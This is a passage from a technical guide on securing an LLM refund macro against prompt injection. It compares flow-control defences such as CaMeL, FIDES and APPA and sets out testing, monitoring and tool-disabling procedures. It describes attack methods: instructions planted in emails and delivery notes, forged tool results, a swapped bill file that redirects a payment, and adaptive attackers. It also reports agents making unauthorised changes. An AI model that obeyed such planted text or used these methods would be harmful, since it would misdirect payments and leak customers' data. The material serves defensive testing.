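- Utility under attack is the same share when attacks are present.
- The attack success rate is the share of attacked runs in which the attacker's goal is achieved.

In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on the 16 banking tasks with and without its policies. Some attacked runs didn't finish, so the totals differ.

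| Model | Policies | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks resisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Off | 66.7% | 239 of 240 |
| GPT-5.2 | On | 37.5% | 231 of 231 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | Off | 70.8% | 378 of 382 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | On | 37.5% | 357 of 357 |

Separating planning from reading stopped nearly all the attacks by itself. Adding the policies stopped the rest, but the agent then completed only about half as many tasks. Garby and colleagues explain why separation alone stopped so many attacks. The banking tests pair 16 tasks with nine attacks, and in 97 of those 144 pairs the attack needs a tool call or file that the task's plan would never include. In the other 47, the attack could succeed through the plan's own steps.

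Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5 on all 97 tasks without attacks, and it completed 49. Stricter policies don't explain all of the failures, because in 22 tasks the model's plan didn't do what the user had asked, both in CaMeL and in the researchers' extension of it.

### FIDES

Costa and colleagues built FIDES at Microsoft. CaMeL's planning model writes a complete program in advance, whereas the one in FIDES chooses one call at a time:

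1. A tool returns a result with a label on each part.
2. FIDES compares each label with the label of the planning model's context. It shows the model any part that is no more restricted than the context, and puts the rest into variables.
3. The planning model can pass a variable to another tool without reading it.
4. It can also have the reading model answer a question about the variable. The answer goes into a new variable with the combined label.
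5. If it really needs to see a variable's contents, it can open it. The context then takes on the variable's label, which limits later calls.
6. Before each call, ordinary code checks the labels on the decision to make the call and on its arguments.

The labels on the decision and on the arguments can differ. A policy might require that only trusted text determine whether to send a message and to whom, but allow the body to contain a summary of an untrusted web page.

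In tests with GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES with its policies switched off. None succeeded with the policies on. AgentDojo's scoring recorded three successes, but the researchers examined them and found them harmless or wrongly scored. The researchers had labelled as untrusted every field that any AgentDojo attack uses, so the result shows that the checks work when the labels are right. An organization has to work out for itself which fields an attacker could write.

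This table gives the percentage of ordinary tasks completed without an attack:

| | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no label checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with label checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Hiding untrusted text in variables let the agent complete some of the tasks that the checks had prevented, except in travel. Most travel tools could run in an untrusted context anyway, and GPT-4o often handled the variables badly. With o1, a stronger model at the time, FIDES completed 68 per cent of the travel tasks instead of 41.

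### Labels that spread too far

The usual objection to these systems is that labels only become more restrictive as a run continues, until the agent can do very little. *SPA* (2026), a later system that also plans before it reads, shows how much this can reduce task completion. Its best configuration without flow control completed 53.0 per cent of AgentDojo's tasks, and only four attacks succeeded, all in banking. With flow control, none succeeded in 949 attacked runs, but completion fell to 29.0 per cent. About 53 per cent of the runs ended at a label check, usually because the plan passed one tool's untrusted output to a more sensitive tool.

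*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) argues that such comparisons between protected and unprotected agents are unfair. The comparisons count a task as failed if the protected agent would have needed a person's approval, but they let the unprotected agent take any action without asking. Few companies would let an unprotected agent make payments without approval. The paper therefore also counts how many approvals each agent needs.

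Prudentia extends FIDES by giving the planning model the labels and policies, so that the model can avoid plans the checks would block. On AgentDojo, it completed up to 9 per cent more tasks than FIDES without any approvals, and reduced the number of approvals needed by a factor of up to 1.9. It can also prompt the user to endorse a piece of data. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions, but if the email is malicious, that one endorsement lets all ten go ahead.

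*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) avoids some of the spread by having a copy of the agent read the untrusted page. The copy starts with the main agent's label and returns only the fields in a schema fixed beforehand, such as a ticket number and a severity level. The system then discards the copy. If the developer has decided to trust fields of that kind, the main agent's label doesn't change. When a check refuses a call, the system looks for permitted ways to proceed. For a large refund, it might request a manager's approval for that exact payment.

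No attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs with three models. The agents completed between 64.2 and 76.7 per cent of tasks on a public benchmark, and between 87 and 91 per cent on the researchers' own. There, one agent's completion rate fell from 88 per cent to 56.5 without the temporary copies, and to 35.0 without the suggested ways to proceed. Completing many of the tasks therefore depended on recovering from refusals.

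Kravchenko and colleagues didn't use AgentDojo, because current frontier models resist its attacks without any defence and its tasks end too soon to test recovery. *AutoDojo* (2026) found that the standard attack succeeded less than 10 per cent of the time against an unprotected DeepSeek-v4-Pro, although attacks that adapt to the defence do better. A low attack success rate on AgentDojo is therefore weaker evidence that a defence works than it was when models were easier to fool.

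Garby and colleagues' own agent, Randori, lets the planning model endorse particular flows in its program before reading any outside data. With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 75 per cent of the banking tasks, twice the rate of CaMeL with its policies on. Across three models, attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs. There were only 16 tasks, so the completion rates are uncertain by around 20 percentage points either way, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a few well-chosen exceptions are worthwhile.

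### The work of labelling

Someone has to write the labels and policies, and a missing one can leave a gap in protection. Microsoft added an experimental version of FIDES to its Agent Framework in May 2026. According to Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), the framework treats the output of any tool without a label as trusted and public. A shop that forgot to label its order lookup could send out delivery notes with no warning. Treating unlabelled data as untrusted and readable only by staff would be safer. APPA marks such data as unknown and blocks it from sensitive tools unless a registered check can establish its label.

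Microsoft also provides a gateway that adds labels to existing MCP servers. For every tool, the developer must specify an output schema, write a function that carries labels from arguments to results, and write or choose a policy. The schema alone may take some effort, since most of the servers surveyed earlier returned only text. A company with four tools could probably do this in a few days, but one with hundreds would need the server makers to supply most of the labels.

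Software can check some policies before a plan runs. Nikolaou and colleagues' CaMeLoT converts the plan into a diagram of every path it could take, then searches for a path that breaks a rule. It could check 22 of CaMeL's 28 AgentDojo policies this way. Most of the others depended on facts that become known only during the run, such as who can open a shared file. CaMeLoT can also check rules about the whole run, which CaMeL's policies can't naturally express because they examine one call at a time. In the refund macro, one such rule might be:

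Always(refund paid ⇒ Eventually(row added))

Every path that makes a payment must later add a row to the spreadsheet. Before any money moved, CaMeLoT would reject a plan that left out the row. For a fixed macro, the developer would need to run this check only when the code changed.

The tracking software can also have gaps. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that Python's exceptions and mutable types make it hard to guarantee where data goes. Garby and colleagues found a specific leak in CaMeL, which makes a variable's label more restrictive only if the program changes the variable. Suppose a variable starts as "rich", and the program changes it to "not rich" if a secret bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the variable stays "rich" and keeps its public label, even though it reveals that the balance is high. Randori's interpreter has machine-checked proofs that rule out this kind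 of leak. An attacker would have trouble exploiting the leak in CaMeL because the planning model writes the program without reading the attacker's text, but a carelessly written program could leak the balance without an attacker.

### When the next step depends on the text

Some tasks can't be planned until someone has read the untrusted text. Costa and colleagues place 43.8 per cent of AgentDojo's banking tasks and 42.9 per cent of its Slack tasks in this category, compared with 10 per cent of travel tasks and 5 per cent of office tasks. It is just about possible to plan in advance for a request like "Pay the bill in this file", but not for "do what this file tells you".

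FIDES can handle some of these tasks by restricting the reading model's answer. Suppose a user wants a calendar entry if any recent email asks for a meeting. The reading model returns only yes or no, which the planning model may see. If the answer is yes, the reading model extracts the date and names into a variable, and the planning model passes the variable to the calendar without opening it. A hostile email could cause a false calendar entry, but a single yes or no can't carry an instruction to do something else. Costa and colleagues left this restriction out of their AgentDojo tests, so their figures don't show how many more tasks FIDES could complete with it.

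Tasks remain dangerous when a file's contents determine which tools the agent runs. In one banking task, the user tells the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely. With CaMeL's policies off, the planning model wrote a program that would run whichever tool the file named. The program followed the pattern correctly but gave the file's author control of the tools.

*AutoDojo* found that attacks succeed more often when users leave more to the agent. In the banking tests, attacks on an unprotected Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 13.9 per cent of the time when the user had specified everything, and 66.7 per cent of the time when the user had left the choice of action open. Many tasks that fit badly with flow control are therefore ones an unattended program shouldn't do.

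The shop can usually avoid such tasks by using a fixed list of categories. The model could classify each email as a refund, an exchange, a question or something else, and the host would run the code already written for that category or pass the email to staff. A hostile email could cause the model to pick the wrong category, but it couldn't create a new one.

### False values on a permitted path

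A value can have the right type and still be false, and its label records only where it came from. Kravchenko and colleagues acknowledge that a hijacked copy in APPA can still return a false value that fits the schema. In an example from Costa and colleagues, an email contains an instruction for the reading model to write an empty summary. FIDES then sends it to the right person, as planned.

The two attacks that succeeded against Randori were also of this kind. The user had asked the agent to pay a bill in a text file, and the attacker had replaced the bill with a different one. The agent read the file, as it was supposed to, and paid the attacker. The same failure occurred in CaMeL's original evaluation, but its developers considered it outside the attacks CaMeL was designed to stop. Blocking all payments based on files would prevent the theft, but it would also stop the agent from paying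 legitimate bills.

Ben could also lie about the crack in the kettle. Neither the labels nor the refund policy can detect that, but a photograph or the returned kettle would help staff decide an expensive case.

### What a fixed macro already provides

The refund macro already separates planning from reading, because the developer plans the steps and the model only reads. This stops attacks that need an extra step, which made up about two-thirds of the pairs in Garby and colleagues' banking tests.

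The remaining attacks work by changing the values. In a fixed macro, the developer can trace each value by reading the code and the tool map, then write down which sources each sink may accept:

| Value at the sink | Permitted source |
|---|---|
| Order to refund | The order system, once the sender or gift code matches |
| Amount | The order total, or a smaller amount that has passed the checks |
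| Recipient of the reply | The address on the order, or the authenticated sender of a matching gift code |
| Text of the reply | Templates, the recipient's own email and record fields that the recipient may read |
| Reason in the spreadsheet | Any source, stored as text and marked untrusted |

The fourth row would have led the developer to remove Ana's delivery note from the model's input. The host can also enforce the list with a few lines of ordinary code, so that a later change to the macro doesn't break it unnoticed:

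```python
@dataclass(frozen=True)
class Labelled:
    value: object
    trusted: bool
    readers: frozenset

def combine(value, *inputs):
    return Labelled(
        value,
        trusted=all(i.trusted for i in inputs),
        readers=frozenset.intersection(*(i.readers for i in inputs)),
    )

def send_reply(recipient, text):
    if not recipient.trusted or recipient.value not in text.readers:
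        raise PermissionError("reader_refused")
    mail.send(recipient.value, text.value)
```

The host has to call `combine` on each model response and pass in everything the model read. If the developer forgets to include the delivery note, the reply will have the wrong label and pass the check.

In its guide to FIDES, Microsoft recommends ordinary tool calls when an agent has no privileged tools, or when all its data comes from one trusted source and goes to one trusted destination. The refund macro reads strangers' emails and spends money, so it meets neither condition. But that advice is for agents that choose their own calls, and a fixed macro with four tools and a few permitted sources does not need a full flow-control system.

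A full system is worthwhile when a model chooses the steps, or when the macro handles records with so many readers that nobody can keep the list correct by hand. The bookkeeper's generated program would probably justify one if it ever needed to email its results, because it reads customers' complaints and its steps change with every question. For now, the bookkeeper can read the answer and send the email by hand, which takes a minute each quarter.

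## Testing the integration before release and after each change

The refund macro now has a spending policy, sandboxes, validation and a list of permitted sources. A mistake in any of them could go unnoticed until someone exploits it, so the developer should test them in this order:

1. Replace the model with hand-written hostile responses and see what the host does.
2. Run code inside each sandbox that tries to get out.
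3. Run the whole macro with a real model and test copies of the four services.
4. Run a large set of ordinary emails and count how many the macro wrongly refuses.
5. Give someone time to attack the macro and learn from each failure.

The first two steps take seconds, so the developer can repeat them after every change to the code.

### Hand-written hostile responses

If a developer sends a hostile email to a real model and no payment goes out, they can't tell whether the host's check blocked the payment or the model ignored the email. *AutoDojo* found that a standard attack succeeded 0.3 per cent of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence. At that rate, a shop that had forgotten to add its amount check could send 300 hostile emails and still have a 40 per cent chance of seeing no wrong payment.

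The shop also can't count on the model to keep resisting. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defences with over 20,000 attacks, using a program that revised the attacks as it went. Every defence that relied on the model eventually failed. A filter written in ordinary code checked each response before the user saw it and leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks.

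The first tests should therefore go straight to the host's code. Pydantic, which makes a Python library for building agents, lets developers put a function of their own in place of the model, and has a setting that blocks accidental requests to a real one. Temporal offers a similar fake model, along with fake tools that return scripted results. A test might look like this:

```python
def test_refund_above_order_total(shop):
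    shop.add_order("A1043", total="42.50", email="customer@example.com")
    shop.fake_model_returns({
        "order_id": "A1043", "refund_amount": 4250.00,
        "reason": "kettle arrived cracked", "reply_text": "Sorry about the kettle.",
    })

    shop.run_macro(sender="customer@example.com")

    assert shop.payments == []
    assert shop.sent_mail == []
    assert shop.staff_queue == ["A1043"]
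```

The full set should include at least these cases:

| Response from the fake model | Correct outcome |
|---|---|
| 42.50 on order A1043 | One refund, one reply, one row |
| 42.51 or 4250.00 on order A1043 | No payment, and the case goes to staff |
| 0, −5, `NaN` or two `refund_amount` fields | No payment |
| Another customer's order number | No payment, and no message with that customer's details |
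| An extra `reply_cc` field | No payment and no message |
| A link to an unknown site in `reply_text` | No payment and no message |
| `=1+2` in `reason` | The spreadsheet shows the characters, not 3 |
| The ordinary response twice at the same moment | One refund |

The first case catches a macro that refuses everything, which would pass most of the other cases. The developer should also disable each check, one at a time, and confirm that its test fails. Otherwise a test might pass for the wrong reason, such as a typo in the fake order number.

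Repeating one of these tests 300 times adds little, because the same code gives the same answer to the same input. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) had a model invent disguised tool names and fed them to a check that accepts only exact matches. The paper treats passing this test as full coverage, which is reasonable for an exact match. A check on amounts, however, can give wrong results for only some numbers, so its tests need values on both sides of every limit.

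For the second step, a small program in each sandbox should try to read the payment key, follow a link out of its folder, contact an outside address and use more memory than its cap, and every attempt should fail.

### Running the whole system

The third step uses the real model, made-up orders, the payment service's test mode, a mailbox that keeps messages without delivering them, and an empty spreadsheet. The developer should reset all of these before each run, so that one run's refund can't affect the next.

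**Planted instructions** should go everywhere an outsider can write, including the email, its attachments, the sender's display name and the delivery note. Some should be crude and others resemble routine business messages, like the note from the accounts team.

**False tool results** test how much the macro depends on correct tool output. *SentryBench* (2026) uses fake tools that return an attacker's content. In the shop's version, the order system could report a total of 425 dollars for order A1043. The refund macro would fail this test because its amount check relies on that total. The developer could also compare the refund amount with the payment service's record of what the customer paid.

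**Malformed messages** include a response that stops halfway, a missing field, and a web page of error text where the host expects JSON.

A **timeout** needs two tests, one in which the fake payment service drops the connection before paying the refund and one in which it drops the connection after. In both, the customer should end up with exactly one refund. *AGIBenchmark* (2026) includes similar tasks, in which the agent gets an inconclusive reply whether or not the change took place. It checks whether the agent finishes the task correctly, whether it repeats the action, and whether it reports the outcome truthfully.

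**Repeated runs** reveal failures that one run can miss. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 507 business tasks, including refunds, 20 times each. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.50 per cent of attempts but completed only 47.53 per cent of tasks all 20 times. Qwen3.8-27B completed 89.35 per cent of tasks at least once but only 10.93 per cent every time. Those models chose their own calls, so a fixed macro should vary much less. Even so, the developer should run each test email about 20 times.

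### Judging by what changed

After each run, the test should compare the database, mailbox, spreadsheet and network log with their earlier state, because the model's account of what happened is unreliable. *BLINDSPOT* (2026) gives the example of an agent that responds cautiously but has shared a restricted file. The paper also does not count an unsafe action as completed just because the agent reports completing it.

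Checking only that the customer got the refund would miss any extra actions. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) instead lists in advance every change that a task permits:

unauthorised changes = changes made − changes permitted

The paper tested 11 models on 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks with no attacker. Of the runs that met the user's goal, 12.8 per cent also included an unauthorised change. Much of this came from ambiguous requests, where the model should have asked a question first. On clear requests, the figure was 4.1 per cent. In one type of failure, the user asked for a reply to a customer about an outage, and the model also commented on an internal ticket.

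For the ordinary refund email, the permitted changes are one refund of $42.50, one message to the customer, one new row and the host's record of the run. The test fails if anything else changes, even if the change looks harmless.

The test should count attempted and completed actions separately. *NOMOS* reports that AgentDojo's scoring counted 10.5 per cent of attacks on a Llama agent's Slack tasks as successes, although no malicious call that would have changed anything was executed. Only completed actions do damage, but a rise in attempts after a model update means the macro is relying more heavily on the host's checks.

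### The two rates to report

- The harmful-action rate is the share of hostile runs in which a harmful action took effect.
- The false-refusal rate is the share of legitimate runs that the macro refused.

A refund of 350 dollars that goes to staff under the 200-dollar rule is not a false refusal, because the shop intended it.

Measuring only successful attacks or only false refusals can make a poor design look good. *NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) tested three small models on network maintenance. With no defence, 82.5 per cent of 240 attacks led to an unsafe action. Blocking the tool that changes network settings cut this to 5 per cent, but also blocked every change a manager had approved. A check against the approval records let through all of the approved changes and none of the 240 attacks. There were only ten approved changes, each tried with three models, so there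 is much less evidence on false refusals than on attacks.

A retailer that runs the macro 5,000 times a day with a false-refusal rate of 2 per cent delays 100 customers a day, which takes more than eight hours of staff time at five minutes each. At the same rate, the shop, with 300 refunds a week, would delay six customers a week. It can estimate its false-refusal rate using past emails with the names changed.

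Some runs will fail because the test itself breaks. If the fake payment service crashes, the run should not count as a blocked attack. *PACE* (2026) reports the rate of such failures separately, and removes a result from its main table if that rate exceeds 5 per cent.

### What 300 clean runs establish

Suppose the macro lets through no harmful actions in 300 hostile runs. The true rate could still be above zero. If each run has a probability p of failing, the chance that n independent runs all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5 per cent gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with the result:

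p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the same formula for small medical trials in which no patient has an adverse reaction. For 300 runs, p is 0.99 per cent, so about 100 of 10,000 hostile messages to the shop could succeed. This is an upper bound at 95 per cent confidence, and the real number may be much lower.

Dividing 3 by the number of clean runs gives nearly the same answer. The bound is about 5 per cent after 60 clean runs and 0.1 per cent after 3,000. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the minimum as 299 runs for a rate of 1 per cent and 2,995 for 0.1 per cent.

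One failure in 300 raises the bound to about 1.6 per cent. After fixing the cause, the developer needs new attacks for the next estimate, because the old ones mainly show whether the fix works on the cases it was written for.

The formula also assumes that runs are independent, but 300 emails made from 30 attacks with ten paraphrases each are not. If one paraphrase fails, the others probably will too. A standard correction divides the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of paraphrases per attack and ρ measures how closely their results agree. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.1, the 300 runs count as about 158 independent runs, and the bound rises to roughly 1.9 per cent. Kaur cautions that this is an approximation and recommends a statistical model of the grouping when it matters. Adding new kinds of attack is better than adding more paraphrases of each.

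### Attackers who adapt

Even with independent runs, the bound applies only if future attacks resemble the test attacks. An attacker can try many wordings, find one that works and send it 10,000 times, so nearly all of those messages might succeed. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found that defences that rarely failed against fixed attacks failed up to 50 per cent of the time on a set of vulnerable cases when the attacks could adapt.

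In the fifth step of the plan, a person or a model plays this attacker and gets the macro's code, a test copy and perhaps two days to make the macro do something harmful. Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial, however many messages it contains, because each attempt depends on the last.

The attacker should also attack a copy of the macro with its checks turned off. If the attacks fail there too, their failure against the real macro is very weak evidence that the checks work. *RAISED* (2026) describes an automated attack search that received no useful signal about which attempts to improve, and does not treat the search's failure as evidence that the defence is robust.

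The payment limits don't depend on these estimates, as long as the code enforces them correctly. The test report should list those limits beside the two rates.

### Testing a tool with planted secrets

Third-party tools need another test, because the shop may not be able to read their code. Tan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-SandboxScan*, describe a scanner, also called SandScope, that plants fake secrets and looks for them in what a tool returns. Whereas SCAN-MCP starts from the code, this scanner runs the tool:

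1. It puts a different made-up secret in each place the tool might read, such as a file, the tool's arguments or an environment variable (a setting that a program receives from its host).
2. It starts the tool in a WebAssembly sandbox if possible, and otherwise as an ordinary program.
3. It asks for the list of functions and calls those that look harmless, using simple arguments that fit their schemas.
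4. It collects the text that a model would see.
5. It searches that text for the secrets, including fragments and simple encodings such as base64.

On 30 programs written for the purpose, the scanner found 16 of 18 problems and raised no false alarms. It then selected 91 of 100 popular MCP repositories to try and completed a basic scan of 35. Most of the others wouldn't build or start. A deeper scan ran 33 of the 35 again, and planted text reached the output of 12.

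Not all of those 12 are vulnerabilities. One tool returned a planted environment variable, which in real use might have held a password. Another only repeated a made-up project name in an error message, as many harmless programs would.

A clean scan is even weaker evidence. The scanner can't detect a secret that a tool has encrypted, compressed or summarised, and it may miss leaks that require a login or several steps. It skips functions that appear to write or delete things, so it would probably skip the shop's payment and spreadsheet tools. It would also miss the blind copies that postmark-mcp sent, because they went out by email and never appeared in text for a model.

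When the scanner runs a tool as an ordinary program, it doesn't isolate it. Tan and colleagues recommend adding a sandbox such as Docker.

The shop can use the same method and search more places. The developer could plant a unique place name in a delivery note and a fake key in each sandbox, run the tests, then search the mailbox, spreadsheet and network log for both. Finding the place name in a reply to a gift recipient would reveal the kind of leak through which Ben learned of Ana's hospital stay. A name or date works better than a random code because a model is more likely to keep it when rewording the note.

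### When something changes

A test result applies only to the versions tested, so the shop should pin every package, the sandbox image and, where the provider allows it, the model's exact version. It should also keep the prompt, schemas and policy under version control.

For MCP tools, InfoQ's *Securing MCP in Production* recommends also pinning the manifest, the list of each tool's name, description and parameters. The host puts the manifest into a standard order and stores its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the text changes. If the hash differs when the server reconnects, the host holds the update and shows a reviewer what changed.

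InfoQ suggests approving cosmetic changes automatically, so that reviewers don't get used to clicking "approve". That is risky if a model reads the descriptions, but the refund macro's model doesn't read them. The reviewer can therefore concentrate on new fields, changed types and new permissions.

The hash doesn't cover what the tool does, so if the tool runs on somebody else's computer, the shop should repeat the planted-secret test every week or so.

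A newer model can also be worse at a particular job. In Li and colleagues' tests, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 58.31 per cent of attempts, against 65.36 per cent for the older GPT-5.4. After a model update, the developer needs to measure both error rates again.

| What changed | What to test again |
|---|---|
| Model, prompt or field names | The whole system, with both error rates |
| Host code or policy | The hand-written responses, then the whole system |
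| A tool, its description or its schema | That tool's results, the planted secrets and the tool map |
| A sandbox or its settings | The escape attempts |
| A credential | One permitted call and one forbidden call |

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) lists insecure updates and the inability to return to an earlier version among the weaknesses of deployed systems. The shop should keep the last tested version ready to run.

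### Watching the live macro

A tool can behave well during testing and misbehave after approval. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, proves that no finite test can rule out an attacker who behaves normally until approval. In trials with AgentDojo's banking tasks, such an attacker caused about two extra security violations in every four tasks after approval. In another test, a continuous monitor that could permanently withdraw approval reduced violations from 12.00 to 3.81 per 24 tasks, though the system also completed fewer tasks.

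To make such monitoring possible, the host should log the following for every run:

- the versions of the model, prompt, policy and tools
- the model's response, and which email it came from
- the result of each check, recorded as "passed", "failed" or "could not finish"
- every tool call, with its arguments, its result and the name of anyone who approved it
- every connection that a sandbox tried to make

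The log should never contain passwords or tokens. The macro should be able to add entries but not change or delete them, and only a few people should be able to read customers' text.

These signs suggest that a check has stopped working:

| Sign | What to look for |
|---|---|
| A payment has no matching "passed" entry | Code that gets around the policy |
| Refusals drop to zero | A check that no longer runs |
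| Refusals jump after an update | A changed format or a model that makes more mistakes |
| The payment service rejects an amount that the host approved | A faulty amount check |
| A tool contacts a new address | A changed or compromised tool |

The shop can compare payments with log entries automatically every night. Alerts about unusual behaviour take longer to set up, because the software first has to learn what is normal. According to an InfoQ article, most servers needed two to three weeks of traffic, and quieter ones needed longer.

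The shop can also send its own live macro a hostile email every day, such as one asking for a 2-dollar refund on a 1-dollar order that the shop placed with its own card. The log will show a refusal if the check works. Otherwise, the 2 dollars go to the shop's own card, and the shop learns of the failure the same day.

### Disabling one tool

When a tool looks compromised, staff should be able to stop it without waiting for the developer:

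1. Turn the tool off in the host, which checks this setting before every call and refuses if the tool is off.
2. Revoke the tool's token at the service that issued it. Deleting the shop's copy doesn't stop someone who has stolen another.
3. Stop any sandbox that is still running the tool.
4. Try the old token and confirm that the service refuses it. Some tokens work until they expire, which is another reason to keep their lifetimes short.
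5. Use the log to find unfinished runs and pass them to staff.

Because each tool has its own token, the others can keep working when one is off. If the spreadsheet add-on is off, the host can still pay refunds and save the rows for later. If the payment or mail tool is off, every refund request should go to staff.

The shop should rehearse and time this with each tool before release. With the policy's limit of 2,000 dollars a day, the shop can afford a one-night delay, but it can't take back a leaked customer list.

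### Acceptance checklist

The payment step should stay off until every item has its evidence.

| Requirement | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Every path from untrusted text to a harmful sink has a check | The dated tool map, with a test named beside each path |
| The host enforces the payment limits whatever the model returns | Passing hand-written tests, which fail when the developer turns the checks off |
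| Each credential permits only its tool's job | The service's list of permissions, and a refused call outside them |
| Sandboxed code can't read keys or reach unlisted addresses | The log of failed escape attempts |
| Each sink treats customers' text as text | A test email and spreadsheet, opened in the programs that staff and customers use |
| Private data reaches only people who may read it | A search for planted names and keys in the mailbox, spreadsheet and network log |
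| A timeout can't cause a second refund | The payment service's records from both timeout tests |
| The harmful-action rate is acceptable | The number of independent hostile runs, the failures and the 95 per cent upper bound |
| The false-refusal rate is acceptable | The number of past emails tested, with the reason for each refusal |
| The macro has faced an adaptive attacker | The attacker's access, hours and attempts, with results for the copy without checks |
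| The live versions are the tested ones | Matching versions and hashes in the test report and the live log |
| A failing check raises an alert | An alert from a rehearsal with one check turned off in the test copy |
| Staff can disable any tool | The date and duration of the last rehearsal, and a refused call with the revoked token |
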